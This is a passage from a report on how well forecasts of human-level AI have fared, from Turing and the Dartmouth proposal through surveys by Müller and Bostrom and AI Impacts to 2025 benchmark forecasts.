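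A high score is easier to get because most of the predictions give a year before which something will not happen, so they come true even if it never happens. Brooks said electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he will be right, although he now says he was far too optimistic. The scorecard is good evidence that he could recognise hype. He has also collected 20 predictions that executives made about self-driving cars by 2017. By his count, 18 were due by the end of 2025 and none had come true.

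The predictions closest to Brooks's century-scale view have not come due. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven more predictions in mid-2026 and left 19 open. The open ones include an AI system with a continuous existence like a mouse's, which he expects no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog, which he expects no earlier than 2048. He does not expect a robot before 2050 that understands people's existence as a six-year-old does. His eight-year record on robots and taxis cannot confirm a forecast for 2200.

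These dates are for what machines can do or seem to be. Brooks also doubts that anyone will copy a brain soon. In 2017 he advised people who hoped to upload their minds to put off dying for "another couple of centuries", citing the slow work on the worm's 302 neurons. His forecast is for a faithful model of the brain, and it is later than the end of Schons's range, in the 2090s.

### Ideas nobody has had yet

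At the end of 1972 McCarthy wrote notes to justify continued military funding for his AI laboratory at Stanford. In them he could say only that human-level intelligence would take "between five years and five hundred years". Nobody could give a definite date, he wrote, because researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems. He thought the field needed at least one major stroke of genius and possibly several. After that, success might take only a few years, or it might require many more discoveries.

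He did not promise his research funders quick results, though he had an obvious reason to. In a 1974 draft article, he repeated that conceptual breakthroughs were almost certainly necessary, and that nobody could estimate what programs to write until those breakthroughs came.

A simple calculation shows why missing ideas make the arrival date of human-level AI uncertain but not necessarily distant. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone will have the next essential idea, and that human-level AI arrives as soon as the last one is found.

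| Ideas needed, one after another | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | about 5 years | about 34 years | about 114 years |
| Five | about 120 years | about 230 years | about 400 years |

If one idea is missing, the wait could easily be five years or a hundred, but if five are missing, it would likely be centuries. The two rows together run from 5 to 400 years, which is close to McCarthy's range, and he did not know how many ideas were missing. A forecaster who uses his argument to predict a late date has to claim that many ideas are missing or that each will be very hard to find.

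Even experts find it difficult to know what is missing. In 1974 McCarthy guessed that the next big improvement in chess programs would come from recognising patterns in a position. But the programs that overtook human players relied on searching through enormous numbers of moves, as Brooks describes. McCarthy also thought that faster computers alone would not yet bring large advances in AI. Deep learning later needed both faster computers and new ideas to succeed.

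McCarthy's estimate was for human-level AI, meaning a program with all of a person's intellectual abilities. A faithful model of the mind probably needs even more new ideas, because psychologists have no theory that covers everything people do and only limited evidence about the mental steps people follow. So it is even harder to estimate when one will arrive.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks estimated that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Neural networks took about seven decades to get from the first computational models of neurons, in 1943, to the image-labelling success of 2012, and people declared them dead many times in between. Language models followed about a decade later. He expects researchers to look for replacements for today's networks, but doesn't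 expect a clear winner before 2036.

If human-level AI needed one more such idea and researchers started on it now, the demonstration would come 10 to 20 years later, between 2036 and 2046. At that rate, it would take about nine to seventeen new ideas, developed one after another, to delay human-level AI until Brooks's date of 2200. If each idea took as long as neural networks did, two or three would be enough to delay it that long. Brooks has not published a list of what those ideas might be.

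## How did the forecasts researchers made between 1950 and 2012 turn out?

Researchers have forecast dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. The most famous forecasts were far too early, and their deadlines passed decades ago. But they came from a handful of people, and the computer scientists polled in 1972 expected a much longer wait. Some sceptics' forecasts also failed.

### The famous forecasts

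The table gives the best-known forecasts up to 1999, including two by sceptics. Turing made his in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Most of the others come from Muehlhauser (2016), who found and read many early forecasts in their original context, and from *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014).

| Forecast | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
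|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of spotting the machine | about 2000 | Missed by about 25 years |
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" | summer 1956 | No major advance that summer |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | a computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 or 1968 | About 30 years late |
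| Simon, 1960, reprinted 1965 | machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | 2016, when he died | Had not happened |
| Shannon, 1963 (sceptic) | copying neurons will not bring "spectacular results within the next decade or two" | 1983 | Right |
| Dreyfus, 1965 (sceptic) | for what computers can do, "the boundary may be near" | none given | Wrong |
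| Minsky, 1967 | "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | "within a generation", or about 1997 | Missed |
| *Life* magazine, 1970, quoting Minsky | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied saying it |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 172 statements, such as "Unused computes on the Internet are being harvested" | 2009 | Volunteers judged 27% true and 15% weakly true |

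Turing's forecast was about a typed conversation in which an interrogator has to decide which of two hidden partners is the computer. The machine had to fool only three interrogators in ten for five minutes, but no program had done so by 2000. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests when it was instructed to play a particular character. On BBC radio in 1952, Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine had any chance in a harder version of the test, with no questions barred.

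The Dartmouth proposal, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", was for ten people to spend two months studying how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues judge its predictions very wrong, because all of these tasks turned out much harder than the organisers thought. This is a little harsh, since the sentence in the table predicted only an advance on at least one of them. But McCarthy, one of the organisers, said fifty years later that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was "harder than we thought".

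The organisers had reasons to be confident, since they had more experience of computers than almost anyone and had seen machines do calculations that only highly skilled people could do. Nobody yet knew that understanding an English sentence would be much harder for machines than such calculations. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time.

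In a 1957 talk, which he and Allen Newell published the next year, Herbert Simon forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Some early researchers had believed that a program that mastered chess would contain the core of human intelligence. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so even if it had arrived on time, it would have been a poor sign that human-level AI was near.

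Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's forecast about "any work that a man can do". Simon went on to write that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs involving rough physical surroundings, unusual problems or dealing with others face to face. However, comparative advantage determines who does which job, and people can have it even where machines are better at everything. The context therefore moderates Simon's forecast about employment, but his plain forecast about what machines would be able to do was wrong.

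The *Life* quotation probably should not count against Marvin Minsky, who denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that Shakey, an experimental robot in California, could travel about the Moon for months by itself, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Still, the forecast that Minsky himself published in 1967 was badly wrong.

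Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) allows a better test because it makes many predictions about a single year. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 separate statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, counting any that had come true by 2011 as correct. In 531 judgements, the volunteers rated 46% of the statements false or weakly false and could not classify 11%. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned rated 102 of 108 predictions correct.

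Armstrong and colleagues find the score volunteers gave Kurzweil's forecasts impressive, since many of the forecasts were quite specific. They are not impressed by Kurzweil's marking of his own forecasts. They conclude that his method, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserves more trust than his personal judgement. Most of these forecasts were about everyday computing, so they only indirectly test his prediction that machines will match people by 2029.

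### What the sceptics got right and wrong

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, published the report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965. He saw that early successes in the young field had repeatedly led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade too. He also understood that the programs would struggle because language is ambiguous, meaning depends on context, and people recognise objects through processes they are not aware of.

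*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) illustrates the language problem with an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. City councillors refuse a group of women a permit to demonstrate "because they feared violence". Here "they" means the councillors, but if the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", "they" means the women. Grammar doesn't settle this, so a reader needs some knowledge of councils and protests, which programs of the 1960s didn't have.

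Dreyfus went wrong when he generalised from the programs of his day to all computers. He wrote that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would have to think about machines that were not digital. Today's language models run on digital computers and easily handle sentences like Winograd's. Dreyfus also dismissed the chess programs of his time, and in 1967 he lost a game to one called Mac Hack.

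Muehlhauser is more generous to Dreyfus. He found that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one that followed hand-written symbolic rules, and that Dreyfus's criticisms of that approach were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But this reading is hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's advice to look beyond digital machines. Dreyfus recognised that the existing methods would fail, but did not foresee that other methods might work on the same kind of computer.

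Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth organisers, has one of the best records of the period. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which components would perform a function as a group and no single component would have an easily described job. Artificial neural networks work roughly like this, although they are programs and not new machines. He expected remarkable progress within ten or twenty years from programs that used rules of thumb, but not from simulated neurons. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

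Some forecasts from these years cannot be scored. At the same event in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the mid-1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. He gave no date, and John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait. By contrast, the librarian Mortimer Taube was wrong when he argued in the same year that computers could not translate because translation requires intuition.

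J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, made a more careful forecast in 1960. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. On that basis, he suggested that people might have 15 years to work in close partnership with computers, but added that "The 15 may be 10 or 500". The partnership has lasted far longer than 15 years.

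An observer in 1965 would have struggled to know whom to believe. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the Dartmouth organisers were experts with a sensible plan, while Dreyfus was an outsider who insulted the people he criticised. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have shared the optimism after fewer than 15 hours of study, spent mostly talking with people like Simon and Minsky, but would have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that he made this guess knowing what happened later.

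### How widespread was the optimism?

In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence took part in a poll, which Michie reported the following year. (He may or may not have run it himself, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*.) One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of a human adult. Muehlhauser gives the results:

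- 27% said 20 years or less.
- 32% said between 20 and 50 years.
- 42% said more than 50 years.

The median answer was 50 years, which meant 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that respondents seem to have had only five options, so some who expected it to take 35 years might have chosen 50. Even so, the median was longer than in almost every later survey she knew of.

Nobody had built human-level AI by 2022, so nearly three-fifths of the respondents were too optimistic. The rest, who had said it would take more than 50 years, were right. Few respondents shared the timetable of Simon's "any work" forecast, although they worked in or near his field. When asked about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

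But the poll came 16 years after the Dartmouth workshop, and researchers had already had some disappointments. In 1966, for example, an official report found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and the US government stopped funding it. The 1972 answers therefore cannot show what most researchers believed in 1957. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early papers gave no opinion on how fast the field would move towards human-level AI. Optimists may have had more reason to write about the field's likely progress.

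Muehlhauser places the peak of over-optimism between 1956 and 1973. A second boom followed in the 1980s, when companies invested in expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One such program, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, before many of its companies failed.

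Muehlhauser thinks this boom was mainly about selling narrow software, though people often describe it as another false promise of human-level AI. The search behind the data set he used found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extended trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Senior researchers were also trying to lower expectations. They introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984 to warn of what might happen if the field promised too much again.

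Polls of researchers and other interested people resumed in 2005. AI Impacts (2015) collected the medians, and the table shows them alongside the 1972 result.

| Year | Who answered | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | computer scientists | 2022 | 50 |
| 2005 | mostly people outside AI | 2085 | 80 |
| 2006 | people at a Dartmouth anniversary conference | 2056 | 50 |
| 2007 | futurists and others | 2050 | 43 |
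| 2009 | people at a conference on AGI | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | AGI researchers and others | 2050 | 39 |
| 2011–12 | AI researchers, in interviews | 2062 | about 50 |
| 2011–12 | AGI researchers, in interviews | 2031 | about 20 |

These polls were small and unrepresentative, but they contradict the idea that researchers have always thought human-level AI was imminent. AI Impacts also compared the medians with forecasts that similar people had published voluntarily. About half of the polls gave later dates than those forecasts would suggest, often by around a decade, and most of the others were in line. People with a surprising forecast are probably more likely to publish it.

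### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to study past forecasts statistically. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance, if there was one, or the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

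The forecast dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that experts were not forecasting well, since people with real insight ought to agree more. They then tested two popular explanations for the dates people choose.

One explanation is the Maes–Garreau law, named by Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of these (22%) predicted AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI (−0.017), so the law seems to be false.

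The other explanation is that people always put AI about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make their work look important but too late for anyone to check. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) predicted AI 16 to 25 years ahead. If they had been spread evenly over the following fifty years, about 12 would have fallen in that range. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence of a preference for predicting AI about twenty years ahead. Of the 33 forecasts they counted as non-expert, 13 (39%) fell in the same range.

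They also compared the 15 forecasts whose dates had passed with the others. The predicted waits followed a similar pattern in both groups, so they suggested that recent forecasters might be making the same mistakes. But human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every forecast whose date had passed was wrong, however good its reasoning. Fifteen forecasts are also too few to reveal much of a pattern.

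The collection drew heavily on a few groups. Muehlhauser sorted a later version and found that 46 of its 65 forecasts came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Some of the original compilers had links with the same circles. A search among machine learning researchers might have produced quite different dates.

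#### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding came from misreading a spreadsheet. The public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The column labelled "expert authority" was one of eight that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, such as by building a model, making a philosophical argument or relying on expert opinion. That label applied to 62 of the 95 forecasts.

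An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated what researchers told him could count as an expert. Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, was in the "expert" group, but the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Rodney Brooks, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Moravec and the mathematician I. J. Good were in both groups because they made more than one forecast. Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries, but many more were doubtful. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which came after the 2014 paper had repeated the claim.

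Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by what people did for a living. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on general-purpose AI.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups seem to differ, with AGI researchers and futurists expecting AI soonest, other AI researchers more cautious, and people outside these fields the most sceptical. These differences are uncertain because the groups were probably small. The percentages fit groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts, which would make the 13% in the "others" row a single forecast. These figures are also not directly comparable with the 34% and 39%, because they cover a range of 10 to 25 years rather than the original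 16 to 25.

The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference to the dates people predict, but it isn't evidence that expertise makes those dates more accurate, or that any of the groups forecasts well. AGI researchers may know more about the problem than others do, or they may have chosen the field because they already thought success was near.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

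Some forecasters did keep moving the date. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, which was 16 years away. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person in about 1994, 24 years away, give or take ten years.

The field as a whole does not fit this pattern as well. In the corrected data, AI Impacts found a median predicted wait of 30 years. The six earliest forecasts all gave shorter waits, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (½ to the sixth power). After that, predicted waits changed little over the decades. The typical predicted wait was thus longer than twenty years, and forecasts varied greatly from person to person. The polls, apart from the interviews with AGI researchers, gave medians of 31 to 80 years.

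Forecasters can reasonably keep predicting the same wait for human-level AI as the years pass, even though this can look like bad faith or wishful thinking. If human-level AI needs one more idea, and there is a 2% chance each year that someone will have it, the median wait is about 34 years, and it is still about 34 years after a decade without success. An honest forecaster would then predict a date ten years later than before. Only forecasters who had said that the work was advancing on a schedule would have to explain the change.

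### Why experts find this so hard

Armstrong and Sotala drew on research by psychologists, including James Shanteau and Daniel Kahneman, into when experts have good judgement. Experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out within a day, and can learn from hundreds of such forecasts a year. An AI researcher who predicts that AI will arrive in thirty years must wait most of a career to learn anything from the forecast, and the event can happen only once.

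Forecasting AI also has most of the other features that go with poor judgement. Experts disagree about what matters, the problem is hard to break into parts, and forecasters have few tools to help them. Armstrong and Sotala found only one clear advantage, which is that people expect such forecasts to contain errors. Expertise in building AI therefore does not make someone good at predicting when it will arrive.

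Forecasters can improve their accuracy by splitting the problem into smaller questions, making predictions that can soon be checked, and writing down a model that others can examine. Experts are often better at building such a model than at guessing the answer, which fits what Armstrong and colleagues found about Kurzweil. But many of the forecasters in the collection gave no basis for their dates except a feeling.

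### Steady work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between goals that people can reach by steady work ("grind") and goals that need new insights. Steady work is fairly predictable. Managers can estimate how long a project will take, at least if they are not directly involved, and even video game makers, who do a lot of creative work, are rarely wildly wrong about release dates. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, is the best example, because the efforts of thousands of engineers averaged out into a steady trend.

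Turing used this kind of reasoning in 1950. He thought that a program of about a billion binary digits might be enough for his test, and that he himself could write about a thousand digits a day. Sixty programmers would then need about fifty years:

60 programmers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 billion digits

By 2000 an ordinary computer had plenty of memory for such a program, but nobody knew how to write one. Turing had wanted a faster method and proposed building a machine that could learn as a child does. Researchers eventually succeeded with machines that learn, but only after many discoveries whose timing he could not have predicted.

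Many later forecasters assumed human-level AI would follow once computers were as powerful as a brain. Armstrong and Sotala accepted such a forecast only if the forecaster could show that no new insight was needed, which few forecasters tried to do. Armstrong and Sotala thought forecasts of whole brain emulation made this case convincingly, but Markram's missed deadline shows that even for emulation, a plan does not guarantee a date.

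#### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala chose the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as an example of a goal that depends on insight. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. Armstrong and Sotala thought the conjecture's age hinted that a solution was probably not close. Predicting AI is harder because AI researchers don't know which insights they are missing, while mathematicians at least know what they have to prove.

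On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that machine checks of the proof's 17 million lines of code finished without errors. Three months earlier, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Informed observers did not foresee the solution, even though the problem was one of the most closely watched in mathematics.

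We can estimate how surprising this was with a simple rule. If we know only that a problem has been open for *T* years, and have no reason to think we are near the beginning or the end of the wait, the chance that it is solved within the next *a* years is *a* / (*T* + *a*). In 2012 the Riemann hypothesis was 153 years old, so the chance of a proof within 14 years was 14 / 167, or about 8%. Armstrong and Sotala were right to think a proof soon was unlikely, but the chance was too high for anyone to rule it out.

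The proof also makes it harder to separate steady work from insight. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler problem towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that this took months of repeated work. If AI can try many more ideas than people can, some insights may come to depend partly on how much computing people will pay for.

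This could bring human-level AI closer if AI can help find the missing ideas. It would not necessarily make the date easier to predict. A computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody has an equally clear test for whether a new idea in AI research is the missing one.

### Judging a forecast made today

Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone, but their confident forecasts failed, which is a good reason to distrust a date that rests only on a researcher's reputation. It also helps to know who made a forecast and whether they volunteered it. People who volunteer a date tend to expect AI sooner than those who answer a poll, and AGI researchers tend to expect it sooner than other AI researchers.

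The rule used for the Riemann hypothesis gives a rough starting point for an outside view, which is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Researchers have been working on AI for 70 years, counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, so by this rule the chance of human-level AI within the next five years is 5 / 75, or about 7%. This estimate ignores everything learned about AI since then and the enormous growth in funding and the number of researchers. Someone who gives a much higher chance has to rely on evidence about present systems, and that evidence may be good enough.

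But these failures do not show that a five-year forecast is wrong. Simon had programs that could solve small logical puzzles, and he guessed that the same methods would extend to everything else. A forecaster in 2026 can point to systems that already do a good deal of paid intellectual work. To judge whether much remains to be done, we have to study those systems rather than count the people who were wrong in the 1960s. Sceptics have been wrong too, and those who said computers would never do a particular thing have often lived to see it done.

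Many of the later forecasts also can't be judged yet. Among those published from 2000 onwards, AI Impacts found a median of 2030 for futurists, 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everyone else. If human-level AI arrives in 2031, the medians for futurists and AGI researchers will have been within two years of the right date, and the median for other AI researchers will have been twenty years too late. If it has not arrived by the 2050s, the forecasts of the early 2000s will look too optimistic, much like those of the 1960s.

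## Have forecasts made since 2012 been too early or too late?

Most forecasts of what AI would be able to do by 2026 were too late, and those about mathematics were too late by decades. Some company leaders and scientists were too early, naming dates, now past, by which AI would replace a profession or outsmart every human. Forecasts of human-level AI can't be judged yet, because the main surveys since 2012 put the year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving at 2040 or later.

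### What researchers told the surveys

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two AGI conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Their version of HLMI only had to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports median dates of 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

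Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied. The response rate was 65% among the AGI conference-goers but only 10% among the Greek researchers. As a result, the AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied. Its median 50% date was the earliest, at 2040, while the other three groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050. The overall median would probably have been later if everyone had replied.

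The average 50% date was 2081, four decades after the median. Respondents could enter any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the average up.

Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the AGI group, 46% included whole brain emulation, or copying a brain, but none of the most-cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom also reprint a poll from the 2006 Dartmouth anniversary conference about when people would understand the brain's mental steps well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 89 people who answered, 29% chose "within the next 100 years or more" and 21% chose never.

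AI Impacts has run four larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its definition of HLMI is stricter because it covers every task. The table gives the 50% dates from the first three surveys, with Müller and Bostrom's for comparison.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | not asked |
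| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

#### Who replies, and how the answers become one date

A low response rate biases a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. When Katja Grace announced the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the survey. Suppose the 15% who replied give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on average, and the other 85% would have said 40%. The average for everyone would be 41.5%, and the 50% date would be later than 2047. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which makes a large bias less likely. But they couldn't check whether the people who didn't reply held different opinions.

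The surveys also combine answers differently. Müller and Bostrom took the median date, while Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averaged the resulting curves. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a person's answers exactly. It also always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never come. Müller and Bostrom provided a "never" box, and 16.5% of respondents ticked it when asked for the date by which HLMI would be 90% likely.

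#### Thirteen years in one year

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the last two, in November 2022. But the dates for the 32 particular tasks included in both of those surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but it is still hard to see which new facts about AI justified moving the HLMI date by 13 years.

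In all three surveys, the forecast date for full automation of labour was more than sixty years after the date for HLMI. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also estimated a date in a third way. Like Hanson, they asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered, in this case since they started working in it. Extrapolating from the answers gives a median of 19 more years, or 2042, five years before the HLMI date.

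The respondents who considered full automation also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues report that the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Three years later, mathematics is one of the fields in which AI has advanced fastest.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Although they had moved their forecasts earlier, the ones for mathematics still turned out to be much too late.

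### How the early milestones turned out

If forecasters judge their uncertainty well, about half of the events they forecast should happen before their 50% dates and half after. A single early or late event therefore doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, and a fair score needs many forecasts.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys asked about the same 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander checked the forecasts in 2023. By his count, the 2016 respondents were too early on six milestones and too late on six. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year. Their one serious error was being 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023, which it had not done.

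The 2022 respondents did far worse, although they had six more years of evidence. Nine milestones had been reached by the time Alexander wrote, all earlier than expected, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that soon. Some had already happened when they answered. The program Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker in 2019, but in 2022 the respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones three months after the survey closed, and respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

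Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem and give the same number whenever they are asked. The median date shift between the two surveys was three years later, halfway between the six years expected if people did exactly this and the zero expected if they kept their original dates. He concludes that the 2016 respondents may have been lucky, because the "medium-sounding" problems happened to be solved after about a medium-sounding number of years.

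Alexander's scoring also could not cover milestones with distant dates. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 2066, but it was doing so by 2026, so that forecast was forty years too late. Their forecast that AI would fold laundry as well as the best humans in about 2021 was too early, because AI still could not do this when Alexander wrote.

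People who forecast as a hobby or for a living also find AI harder to predict than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The analysis compared the site's forecasts with a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened before. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The site may have chosen harder questions about AI, so this does not prove that AI itself is less predictable.

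### A year of benchmark forecasts

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast that year. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

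The table gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The last column divides the actual gain by the gain they expected, so 100% would be a perfect forecast.

| Benchmark | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
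| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |

These are good forecasts. OpenAI published the first results from its o3 model while the survey was open, which helped some respondents because o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. The largest error was on Cybench. Based on the reasons respondents gave, Epoch AI thinks many of them ignored the trend in earlier scores or expected companies to keep quiet about a model that was good at hacking.

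Respondents' forecasts of wider effects were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's sales, multiplied up to a year) of $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was too low because it relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The two main companies had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. But many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold even from $6.4 billion.

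They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. But they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the figure was about 0.6%. Epoch AI notes that some of the people with the highest forecasts expected effects on jobs that did not happen.

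### Experts, superforecasters and the public

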